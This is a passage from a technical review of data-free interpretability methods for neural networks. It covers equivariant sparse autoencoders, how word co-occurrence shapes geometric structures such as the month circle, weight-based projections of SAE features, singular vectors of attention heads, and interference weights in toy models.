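| Curve facing right | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ | $n_1$ |
| Horizontal line | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$ |

An ordinary SAE would have only the first column, where the two curve features are perpendicular and look unrelated. With all four columns, moving the second row one place to the right makes it identical to the first. Gorton therefore measures the similarity of two features as the highest cosine over all such rearrangements. The third row repeats after two columns because a line looks the same after half a turn.

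On one layer of InceptionV1, this similarity sorted the features into clusters that largely matched the families known from earlier work. The clusters for an ordinary SAE were less distinct. But Gorton judged the clusters from two-dimensional plots and gave no score. The comparison also used the rotation-aware similarity for the crosscoder and plain cosines for the SAE, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the crosscoder's features rather than the similarity measure.

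The method needs a large set of images, and the researcher has to choose the transformations in advance. This is easy for rotations, which apply to any image, but it would be much harder for text. For example, moving every month forward by one changes only texts that mention months, and a researcher who thought of trying it would already have guessed that the month features form a family.

### One matrix for each rotation

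A crosscoder's decoder grows with the number of transformations. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by assuming that rotating the image has a simple effect on the activations, namely that a single matrix $M$ turns the activations for an image into those for the same image rotated by 90 degrees. Applying $M$ twice should then give the activations for half a turn. They fitted $M$ for several vision networks and measured how much of the variance in the transformed activations it explained:

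| Network | Assuming that rotation changes nothing | Using the fitted matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, simple shapes | 17.6% | 99.3% |
| MLP, simple shapes | 66.8% | 99.8% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Galaxy classifier | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Blood-cell model | 77.7% | 88.3% |

The assumption holds well for the small networks and less well for the blood-cell model. In some networks, rotation barely changes the activations (first column), so there is little change to model with the matrix.

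Erdogan and Lucic train the SAE separately, so that it gives nearly the same feature values for every rotation of an image. One feature can then stand for a whole orbit, and $M$ supplies the orientation. Classifiers that used the outputs of these equivariant SAEs were more accurate than those that used ordinary SAEs or group crosscoders, often even when the equivariant SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. This is partly expected for galaxies and blood cells, whose type doesn't depend on orientation. However, some of the tests on simple shapes were about orientation, and the equivariant SAEs also had the best average results there.

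The fitted matrix $M$ could also help with data-free analysis. An analyst can take a stored decoder vector $d$, compute $Md$, $M^2d$ and $M^3d$, and look for matches in an ordinary dictionary without running more images. Fitting $M$ still takes data, though, and the analyst still has to guess the symmetry.

### Why the months form a circle

Text has no obvious counterpart to rotating an image, yet language models arrange the months around a circle, much like the weekdays. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to how often words appear near each other. They measure the association of words $i$ and $j$ by

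$$A_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words close together and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$. The association is zero if the words occur independently and positive if they appear together more often than chance. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word, approximately choose vectors whose inner products match these associations. The table of associations therefore becomes the Gram matrix of the word vectors.

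Suppose that the association of two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar: 1 for a season with itself, $\tfrac12$ for neighbours and $\tfrac14$ for opposites. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is circulant:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

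Multiplying it by $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ gives $(\tfrac34, 0, -\tfrac34, 0)$, so this vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\tfrac34$. So is $(0, 1, 0, -1)$. These two vectors are a cosine and a sine wave with a period of one year, sampled once per season. The other eigenvectors are the constant vector $(1,1,1,1)$, with eigenvalue $\tfrac94$, and the alternating vector $(1,-1,1,-1)$, with eigenvalue $\tfrac14$. To get a season's coordinates, one scales each eigenvector to length one, takes the season's entry and multiplies it by the square root of the eigenvalue:

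| | Constant | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spring | 0.75 | 0 | 0.61 | −0.25 |
| Summer | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Autumn | 0.75 | 0 | −0.61 | −0.25 |

The cosine and sine columns place the seasons at equal steps around a circle. The constant column adds a component that all four share, and the alternating column adds a small component whose sign flips from one season to the next.

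The same thing happens with twelve months. If words $k$ steps apart have association $C(k)$, then the two words $k$ steps either side of word $i$ together contribute

$$C(k)\big[\cos\theta(i+k) + \cos\theta(i-k)\big] = 2\,C(k)\cos(\theta k)\,\cos(\theta i),$$

which is a multiple of the original wave. Every wave that fits a whole number of times into the year is therefore an eigenvector. When the association falls off steadily with distance, as it roughly does for months, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The circle then dominates, and faster waves add ripples.

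Karkada and colleagues measured the associations in English Wikipedia and found they were close to this pattern. Both word embeddings and activations from Gemma 2 2B had the predicted shape. Historical years, which don't wrap around, formed an open curve instead. In the word embeddings, this curve had kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

They also removed the direct evidence by treating every pair of months as if the two occurred independently. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months around a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for instance, appears near "December" more often than near "August". An embedding with far fewer dimensions than the 25,000 words in the vocabulary keeps only the strongest patterns across all the words, and the entries for pairs of months hardly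 affect those patterns. In a smaller test, the months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order.

The proof covers word embeddings but not transformers. It also assumes that the association matrix has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. The theory still predicts the relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not their absolute scale. If word statistics are enough to produce a circle, finding one in a model's weights is weak evidence that the model computes with it. GPT-2 is consistent with this, since it has a weekday circle but fails at weekday arithmetic.

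### Do categories form simplices?

Other patterns of association give other shapes. With four words, the eigenvalues after the constant one are:

| Associations | Remaining eigenvalues | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons: ½ for neighbours, ¼ for opposites | ¾, ¾, ¼ | a circle with a ripple |
| Unordered categories: ½ for every pair | ½, ½, ½ | a regular tetrahedron |
| Two branches of a tree: ½ within a branch, ¼ across | 1, ½, ½ | two separate pairs |

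Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported the second and third kinds of structure in the token vectors of Gemma's unembedding matrix. They estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They concluded that categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a simplex, in this case a tetrahedron. They also concluded that a specific concept differs from a more general one in a perpendicular direction:

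$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}).$$

Before making these comparisons, they whitened the token vectors, which means they rescaled the space so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction.

The simplex claim is weaker than it sounds, because the simplex need not be regular. Any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four points in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane. The abstract Park and colleagues published in 2025 refers to polytopes, a broader class of shapes, and no longer mentions simplices. Golechha and colleagues got similar shapes from categories of unrelated objects, and also from animal categories in a matrix of random numbers. Joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

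Perpendicularity can also arise without any meaningful hierarchy. Suppose whitening makes the vectors of all tokens perpendicular, with length one. Put tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ in an arbitrary category, and let $\ell = (a+b+c)/3$ be its vector. Then $\langle \ell, a\rangle = \tfrac13$ and $\langle \ell, \ell\rangle = \tfrac13$, so

$$\langle \ell,\, a - \ell\rangle = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0.$$

Golechha and colleagues give a similar example that uses sums instead of averages. The relation fails for sums, but the argument works with averages. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular, but random vectors in that many dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02.

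*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) repeated the perpendicularity test with a control. The cosines were near zero when a concept was paired with its true parent, and clearly different from zero when it was paired with a randomly chosen one. The control doesn't answer the objection, because meaningless categories would give the same results. If $\ell'$ is the average of three other tokens, the cosine between $a - \ell'$ and $\ell'$ is $-\tfrac12$. The cosine is zero for the true parent because the parent's vector is an average that includes the child's own tokens.

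Their second test is more convincing because it uses individual words rather than averages. They took trees of 15 words from WordNet, such as organisms divided into plants and animals, and assumed that the association between words falls exponentially with their distance in the tree. The predicted eigenvectors separate the main branches first and then the smaller ones. With or without whitening, the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix for Gemma's token vectors matched this prediction much better than they did when the words were shuffled. So Gemma's vocabulary matrix reflects the hierarchy, although simplices and perpendicular directions are poor evidence for it. As with the months, Nava and Wyart argue that word statistics can produce this arrangement without any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

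### How an input encoding can hide a symmetry

A network can also learn a symmetry that a test on its weights fails to find. Chiba, Sugiyama and Uranishi (2026), in *Observable- and Positional-Encoding-Dependent Symmetry Readout from Neural Network Weights*, trained small networks to compute how far a point in the plane lies from the boundary of a shape. A fixed encoding first turns the point's coordinates into a list of sines and cosines, which the first weight matrix $W_0$ then reads. If rotating the point has the same effect as multiplying this list by a matrix $\rho$, an analyst can test for the symmetry without any inputs, by computing

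$$S = \frac{\lVert \rho^\top G \rho - G \rVert}{\lVert G \rVert}, \qquad G = W_0^\top W_0.$$

A score of zero means that the rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

The test depends on whether $\rho$ exists. One of the encodings contains sines and cosines of $x_1$ and, separately, of $x_2$. A quarter turn takes $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(-x_2, x_1)$, which only swaps entries of the list and changes some signs, so $\rho$ is easy to write down. A third of a turn changes $\sin(\pi x_1)$ into

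$$\sin\!\Big(\pi\big(-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_2\big)\Big).$$

Expanding this gives products of a function of $x_1$ and a function of $x_2$, which no weighted sum of the original entries can produce. So no exact $\rho$ exists, and the exact test cannot reveal a triangle's threefold symmetry, however well the network has learned the triangle. A second encoding, with three axes 120 degrees apart, allows rotations by 120 degrees but not by 90.

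Where no exact $\rho$ existed, Chiba and colleagues used the best approximation. Hexagons and six-pointed stars turned by 60 degrees scored 0.33 to 0.39 with three axes and 0.71 to 0.81 with two, so the encoding clearly matters. But even the lower scores are far from zero, and the threshold for detection was 0.05. With two axes, quarter turns that the encoding represents exactly still scored about 0.2. With three axes, an equilateral triangle scored 0.48 for a third of a turn.

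The result rules out only weight-based tests that represent a rotation as a matrix acting on the encoded input. Part of the theorem holds by definition, because it counts only symmetries that the encoding can represent. The weights still determine the network's output at every point, so running the network on rotated points could reveal the triangle's symmetry. Even so, an analyst who finds no symmetry in a weight matrix should check whether the input encoding could have represented one.

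The input format can also create patterns. Gemma 2 splits years into separate digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly, although they are at least a century apart.

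## What do the model's own weights say a feature reads and writes?

Instead of comparing a feature's vectors with each other, an analyst can multiply them with the model's own matrices. The results form a profile of what the feature reads and writes. Liu and Deng compute four such products for each SAE feature:

| Product | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Encoder vector with the embedding matrix | which input tokens switch the feature on |
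| Decoder vector with the unembedding matrix | which output tokens the feature promotes |
| Decoder vector with a head's query matrix $W_Q$ | what the feature makes a position look for |
| Decoder vector with a head's key matrix $W_K$ | which searches the feature makes a position attract |

The first two products give one score per token. The last two concern an attention head in the next layer, which turns every position in the text into a query vector and a key vector of $m$ dimensions each. If feature $i$ is present at the position that is looking and feature $j$ at another position, both with strength 1, the pair adds

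$$s_{ij} = \frac{\langle W_Q d_i,\; W_K d_j\rangle}{\sqrt m}$$

to the head's score for that other position. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, then turns them into shares of attention. Unlike a cosine, $s_{ij}$ can differ from $s_{ji}$, so it can show that one feature attends to another but not the reverse.

### Features that share readers

Two features can have similar profiles even if their decoder vectors are perpendicular. Suppose a head has the single query row $(3,3,0)$:

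| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Score for "ice", with unembedding vector (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Score for "trust", with unembedding vector (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Query in this head | 3 | 3 |

A and B promote different tokens, but they make a position look for the same things.

To compare features by the tokens they promote, one can take the inner product of their lists of scores. If the columns of $U$ are the tokens' unembedding vectors, this is

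$$\langle U^\top d_i,\, U^\top d_j\rangle = d_i^\top (UU^\top)\, d_j.$$

The matrix in the middle is the frame operator of the vocabulary. If the token vectors were spread evenly in all directions, this comparison would agree with the decoder cosine. The more unevenly they are spread, the more the two measures can differ.

### Which features have a coherent list of tokens?

Liu and Deng applied these products to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They call a feature semantic if its token scores pass three tests:

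- **Spelling.** The ten highest-scoring tokens must be spelled alike, as measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into another.
- **Meaning.** The embeddings of those ten tokens must have a high average cosine.
- **Concentration.** A softmax turns the 100 highest scores into shares $p_t$, whose entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$ must be low. It is 0 if one token has the whole share and about 4.605 if all 100 are equal.

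One feature that passes in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" in several languages. The spelling test makes the definition narrow, because it gives "doctor" and "nurse" a similarity of zero.

For the output side, Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. On average across layers, 24.01% of features passed all three tests in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B. These figures depend heavily on the cutoffs, so they don't measure what fraction of features have a meaning. Moving the cutoffs from the median to the 25th percentile raises both figures to about 50%, and moving them to the 75th lowers both to about 10%.

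The pattern across layers is more stable. In both Gemma models, the share of semantic features is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the input side gives a similar curve. Llama uses separate matrices, and its two sides differ. On the output side, almost no early features pass, but over half do in the final layer. On the input side, many early features pass, but almost none do after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng conclude that early features recognise input tokens and late ones predict output tokens. However, passing the input-side cutoff for concentration is weak evidence of selectivity, because the cutoffs lie between 4.597 and 4.605, which a feature can meet with nearly equal scores for 100 tokens.

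Liu and Deng checked the labels by giving a language model each feature's top five tokens and having it classify whether they shared one meaning. Its answers matched the results of the three tests about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the sample included only features that passed or failed all three tests, so it left out those with mixed results, which are the hardest cases.

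### Does removing a feature affect its tokens?

Liu and Deng tested the output side causally on up to 100 semantic features in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama. For each feature, they found the text on which it fired most strongly, subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream, and measured the change in the score of the feature's top token. For comparison, they then removed a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length.

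Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature. This is good evidence that the projection identifies a token the feature affects. It doesn't show that semantic features are more influential in general, because there was no reason to expect the other feature to affect that token. The semantic feature was also firing at its peak, whereas the other only had to be firing. The measure ignores the sign of the change, so it doesn't show whether the feature promotes or suppresses the token.

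*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on a token list alone. It measures how well a feature's top tokens match the text it fires on, and separately how well they match its effect on what the model writes. Features that score well on the output measure are good for steering, but a high score on the input measure doesn't make a feature useful for this, even if its tokens look relevant.

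Token lists can suggest inputs that a corpus missed. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used a token list to describe a supposedly dead feature as being about gaming, then used the description to activate it. This is only one example, but recording activations on the original corpus would have revealed nothing about that feature.

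### Which features steer attention?

For attention, Liu and Deng imagined a position that contains only feature $i$ and attends to positions that each contain one feature from the dictionary. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, over 95% of its attention goes to ten features. They call it a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it over 25% of their attention on average.

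| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These simulated shares may exaggerate how selective the features are in real text, because the calculation rescales each decoder vector as if it were the entire residual stream. If two features each make up only a tenth of the vector at their position, they contribute a hundredth of the simulated score. That would reduce a lead of 6 to 0.06, and one position would get only 6% more attention than another instead of about 400 times as much. The simulation could also understate selectivity, since Liu and Deng point out that real features compete with a few hundred active features rather than the whole dictionary.

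They also tested these labels by removing features. Removing a query specialist changed its head's attention more than removing a comparable non-specialist in 93 to 100% of pairs. For key hubs, the figure was 88 to 98%, but the effects were small in absolute terms. The average share of attention from later positions changed by a median of at most 0.003. The numbers of specialists and hubs also rise and fall every two layers in Gemma, whose layers alternate between attending to nearby text and to all of it. Llama's layers don't alternate, and it lacks this pattern, which suggests that the profiles reflect how the model works.

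Roughly three quarters of Gemma features have no coherent token list, and some of these steer attention. In most of Gemma's layers, non-semantic features have higher attention scores on average than semantic ones, although the two groups overlap substantially. In Llama's early layers, the features that recognise input tokens can have the higher scores, so steering attention is not limited to features without a token meaning.

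Other features may have roles that these products miss. An MLP might read the feature, or an attention head might read it several layers later. A feature might suppress a coherent set of tokens, which would appear at the bottom of its list. Feature splitting can also divide one role among several features, none of which passes a threshold alone. The label "non-semantic" therefore means only that a feature failed these tests.

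### Splitting a neuron without an SAE

Liu and Deng's profiles still depend on an SAE. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start instead from the weight vector of a single neuron, which often mixes several concepts. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions that give a few tokens extreme scores and the rest similar ones. It measures this with the excess kurtosis of the token scores $s$, which have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

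$$\mathrm{Kurt}(s) = \text{mean of } \left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3.$$

A bell curve has kurtosis 0. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a direction that gives ten tokens a score of 1 and the rest 0 has a kurtosis of about 95. Adding a similar direction for ten other tokens reduces this to about 45, so increasing the kurtosis tends to separate the two. Neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept also tend to have high kurtosis. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in another.

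ROTATE reflects the neuron's vector $w$ into a new vector $v$ of the same length, choosing the reflection that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(U^\top v)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w).$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest keeps $v$ close to $w$. ROTATE then hides the tokens that stood out so that it doesn't find the same direction again. It repeats the search 50 times, all without running the model.

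Avrahamy and colleagues tested the directions on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each direction and wrote texts to match, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired more strongly on these texts than on others. In a second test, a judge chose which of five descriptions explained why the neuron fired on a given text. The researchers compared the results with those for the SAE features closest to each neuron's weights.

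| | ROTATE | SAE features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions whose texts activate the neuron | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| Correct choices among five descriptions | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

They also combined the descriptions for each neuron and compared them with descriptions based on the texts that activate it most. On texts that activated the neuron moderately, a judge preferred ROTATE's descriptions to those of a strong activation-based method in 63 to 69% of comparisons. On the texts that activated it most, ROTATE nearly tied with a method that combines example texts with the neuron's token scores. The language model that described ROTATE's directions saw example texts as well as token lists, so these results are not purely data-free. But they described SAE features in the same way, and ROTATE still did better, so the examples alone don't explain its advantage.

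In one check by Avrahamy and colleagues, on a sample of neurons in Gemma-2-2B, the top tokens of ROTATE's directions had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the original neuron's own list, compared with about 128,000 for random tokens. They see this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that a direct projection misses, but it also means the neuron's original vector gives most of those tokens no special score. A list of them therefore needs to be checked against the neuron's behaviour.

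### Splitting attention heads into singular vectors

For whole matrices, researchers often use singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$Wx = \sum_k \sigma_k\,\langle u_k, x\rangle\, v_k.$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along $u_k$, multiplies that by a strength $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $v_k$. The reading directions $u_k$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the writing directions $v_k$. For example, a matrix that turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,3)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$ has two parts, with strengths 3 and 1.

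In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) applied this to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. They decomposed each head's value-output matrix, which determines what information the head copies from the positions it attends to, and approximated each writing direction as a sum of text vectors from a large list of concepts. They added concepts one at a time, balancing how well each explained the rest of the direction against how well it fit the concepts already chosen. One direction came out as shades of red, another as winter scenes, and a third as pairs of people or objects.

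To test these labels, the researchers edited CLIP for Waterbirds, a set of images in which some birds appear against the wrong background. A language model picked the directions labeled with background concepts, and the researchers set those directions' strengths to zero. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. Removing whole heads chosen by an activation-based method raised it to 68.0%, slightly less than the weight-based edit did.

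CLIP is a favourable case because its text encoder supplies names in the same space as its final image representations, and Gentile and colleagues focused on the last four layers. Even sums of 50 concepts didn't fully reproduce every direction, but replacing the last layer's directions with these approximations barely reduced accuracy. The method also described what changed when CLIP was fine-tuned on flowers, pets or birds, as most singular vectors of the difference between the old and new weights matched the new subject.

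Singular vectors need not coincide with features, because singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other and features in superposition are not. If a head treats two features with equal strength, any two perpendicular directions in their plane are equally valid singular vectors. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) derives when the two should match for the product of the query and key matrices. It proves that if a head attends only when feature $x$ is at the looking position and a particular feature is at the other, training gives a matrix with one reading direction for $x$, proportional to $F^{-1}x$, where $F$ is the frame operator of the features at the looking position. If the features are evenly spread, this direction is $x$ itself. Otherwise it can tilt away from $x$ to avoid interference, as an encoder vector does. For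 example, with two features 60 degrees apart in a plane, it is perpendicular to the other feature and therefore 30 degrees from $x$.

In a toy model with features as unevenly spread as those in GPT-2, the match was still good, with an average cosine above 0.75. For real models, the evidence is indirect. Franco and colleagues studied heads in Pythia-160M that help the model decide which name completes a sentence, and typically needed only one to four singular vectors to account for where a head attended. Rotating the singular vectors at random removed this sparsity. But the most important vectors often had small singular values. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, likewise found that the directions that matter for a task in GPT-2 are not simply those with the largest singular values. An analyst who has only the weights can therefore list the directions but can't tell from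 their singular values which ones a task uses.

### Does normalisation invalidate the products?

The main technical objection is that these products simplify layer normalisation, which depends on the input. In its standard form, with $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, it is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain that the division by $\sigma$ is the one part that neighbouring matrices cannot absorb. At a given position, $\sigma$ is the same for every token, so it changes the size of a feature's token scores but not their order.

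The feature itself also affects $\sigma$, which is a harder problem. Suppose the residual stream vector has length 10 and a feature contributes a part of length 3, perpendicular to the rest. Removing the feature shortens the vector to 9.54, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains by about 5%. This changes the scores of tokens unrelated to the feature.

Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Estimates that held $\sigma$ fixed differed from the heads' true direct effects by 49% of the average effect. The researchers then replaced $\sigma$ with a constant and fine-tuned the model to compensate, which eliminated the error. The same change worked for all four sizes of GPT-2 and raised the prediction loss slightly, by 0.03 to 0.10 on filtered text. The products are then exact for the altered model, but not for the original.

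Liu and Deng normalise each decoder vector separately. They respond to the objection by arguing that their conclusions depend only on ranking the features correctly. Across 128 heads in Gemma-2-9B, they compared the rankings with and without this normalisation. The average rank correlations per layer were 0.90 to 0.99 for queries and 0.88 to 0.98 for keys. This shows that their choice of approximation matters little, but both versions leave out the other features present in real text. The removal experiments are stronger evidence because they use the model's actual normalisation.

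### Middle-layer features that match no token

The other objection is that comparing a middle-layer feature with the unembedding matrix ignores the later layers, which can transform the feature's contribution before it reaches the output. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) tested this by adding singular directions from Gemma-2-2B's matrices to the residual stream and comparing the change in all token scores with the change predicted from the unembedding matrix.

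| Layers | Rank correlation, MLP directions | Rank correlation, attention directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The test was small, with at most eight texts per direction, but the increase with depth is clear for the MLP directions. *Traveling Words* (2023) had a similar problem with value-output matrices, finding no interpretable pattern in the heads of layer 0 and only one interpretable head in layer 5.

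Liu and Deng's results for early layers look better, since removing a semantic feature in layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B had the larger effect in 92% of pairs. But they selected features with coherent token lists and checked only one token for each. Manvi and Tajreen compared the ranking of the entire vocabulary, using directions they had not selected by token meaning. So a coherent list seems informative even in an early layer, but a feature with an incoherent list could still have an important role elsewhere. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE misses components that track position or regulate the model's confidence, because these can lie in directions perpendicular to the vocabulary. To find out what such features do, an analyst has to follow their decoder vectors to the features that read them in later layers.

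## Why do many connections visible in the weights never matter?

The direct effect of one feature on a later one depends on the inner product of the first feature's decoder vector with the second's encoder vector:

$$V_{ij} = \langle d_i, e_j\rangle.$$

This product is the virtual weight from $i$ to $j$, and it is the same for every input. A table of all the virtual weights looks like a complete wiring diagram of the network, but in practice almost every pair of features has some connection, and many of the strongest connections join unrelated features.

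Superposition makes such connections unavoidable. Take the triangle of unit vectors $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ again, and suppose that a later layer needs a full-strength copy of feature 1 and a weak copy of feature 2. If it reads the plane with $w_1$ and $0.3\,w_2$, the virtual weights are:

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
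| Weak copy of feature 2 | −0.15 | 0.3 | −0.15 |

Only the weights of 1 and 0.3 are useful to the network. The other four are interference weights. No choice of reading vectors would remove them, because the three feature vectors add up to zero, so the weights in each row must too. Two of the interference weights are larger than the useful weight of 0.3.

### Toy models with known connections

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) saw signs of interference in the weights from features to output tokens in a one-layer language model. They couldn't confirm it because nobody knew which connections the model needed. Olah, Turner and Conerly (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025) therefore trained small networks whose correct connections they had chosen.

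The first network compresses 100 features, each present 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and reads them back with a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues used this toy model to study how a network stores features, but it is also a very simple circuit that copies each feature to itself. The ideal table of connections has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The actual table is the Gram matrix of the feature vectors. If those vectors all have length one, its 9,900 off-diagonal entries must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

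Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways:

- **Distance from the ideal.** Imagine a larger network with a free weight for every pair of features, and let $U^*_{ij}$ be the weight it would learn. The interference in the observed weight $U_{ij}$ is $U_{ij} - U^*_{ij}$.
- **Effect on the loss.** Remove $U_{ij}$ alone and measure how much the loss rises. If it doesn't rise, the weight is interference.

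The definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the network learns 0.8, the first definition counts the difference of $-0.2$ as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as real. They can also disagree about correlated features, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found that overlaps between features that fire together can be helpful. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. A dictionary of ten million features has a hundred trillion pairs, and the second definition requires a separate test for each pair.

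Olah and colleagues also trained a second copy of the network from a different random seed and compared each weight with its counterpart. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy did not predict those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. Both copies have to learn the same circuit, but they can arrange the features differently.

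This comparison suits data-free analysis because it requires no inputs once both networks exist. However, the analyst has to know which features in the two networks correspond. This is easy in the toy model and for tokens, but many SAE features have no counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed.

### Why size alone doesn't separate them

Ignoring small weights worked fairly well in the first toy model, but not for some features in the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied. For example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had real and interference weights of similar size.

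To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying circuit with a more complicated one:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v), \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{up}}W_{\mathrm{down}}\,x + b).$$

The first formula is the target, and the second is the network trained to imitate it. $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ compresses the 128 features into 16 dimensions. The matrix $A$ divides the features into eight groups of 16 and connects about a tenth of the pairs within each group, with strengths between 0 and 1. So only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are real. In the trained network, the virtual weights $W_{\mathrm{up}}W_{\mathrm{down}}$ for real connections had much the same range of sizes as many of the weights for connections that aren't real.

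The result shows that overlap is possible but not how common it is. Olah and colleagues had to search for suitable settings, and the pattern they wanted did not last if they trained the network to convergence. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern consistently just by keeping $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ fixed during training.

Another toy model suggests why some interference weights get so large. It has two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occur together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Training penalises interference only when it causes errors, and interference between features that never occur together causes none. A large virtual weight can therefore mean that two features are unrelated.

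### Six families of virtual weights in a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, looked for the same effect in a transformer trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has no layer normalisation, so products of its matrices are exact. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction so the output stayed the same.

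They then multiplied out every path through the model, from the inputs (the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text) to the logits (the scores for the next token).

| Family | What each weight describes | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | direct effect of an input on a token's score | 21.0 |
| Tokens → features | direct effect of an input on a feature | 21.0 |
| Features → logits | effect of a feature on a token's score | 16.8 |
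| Tokens → attention → logits | effect of an input on a token's score when a head attends to it | 83.9 |
| Tokens → attention → features | effect of an input on a feature when a head attends to it | 83.9 |
| Query–key | how strongly one input makes a head attend to another | 104.9 |

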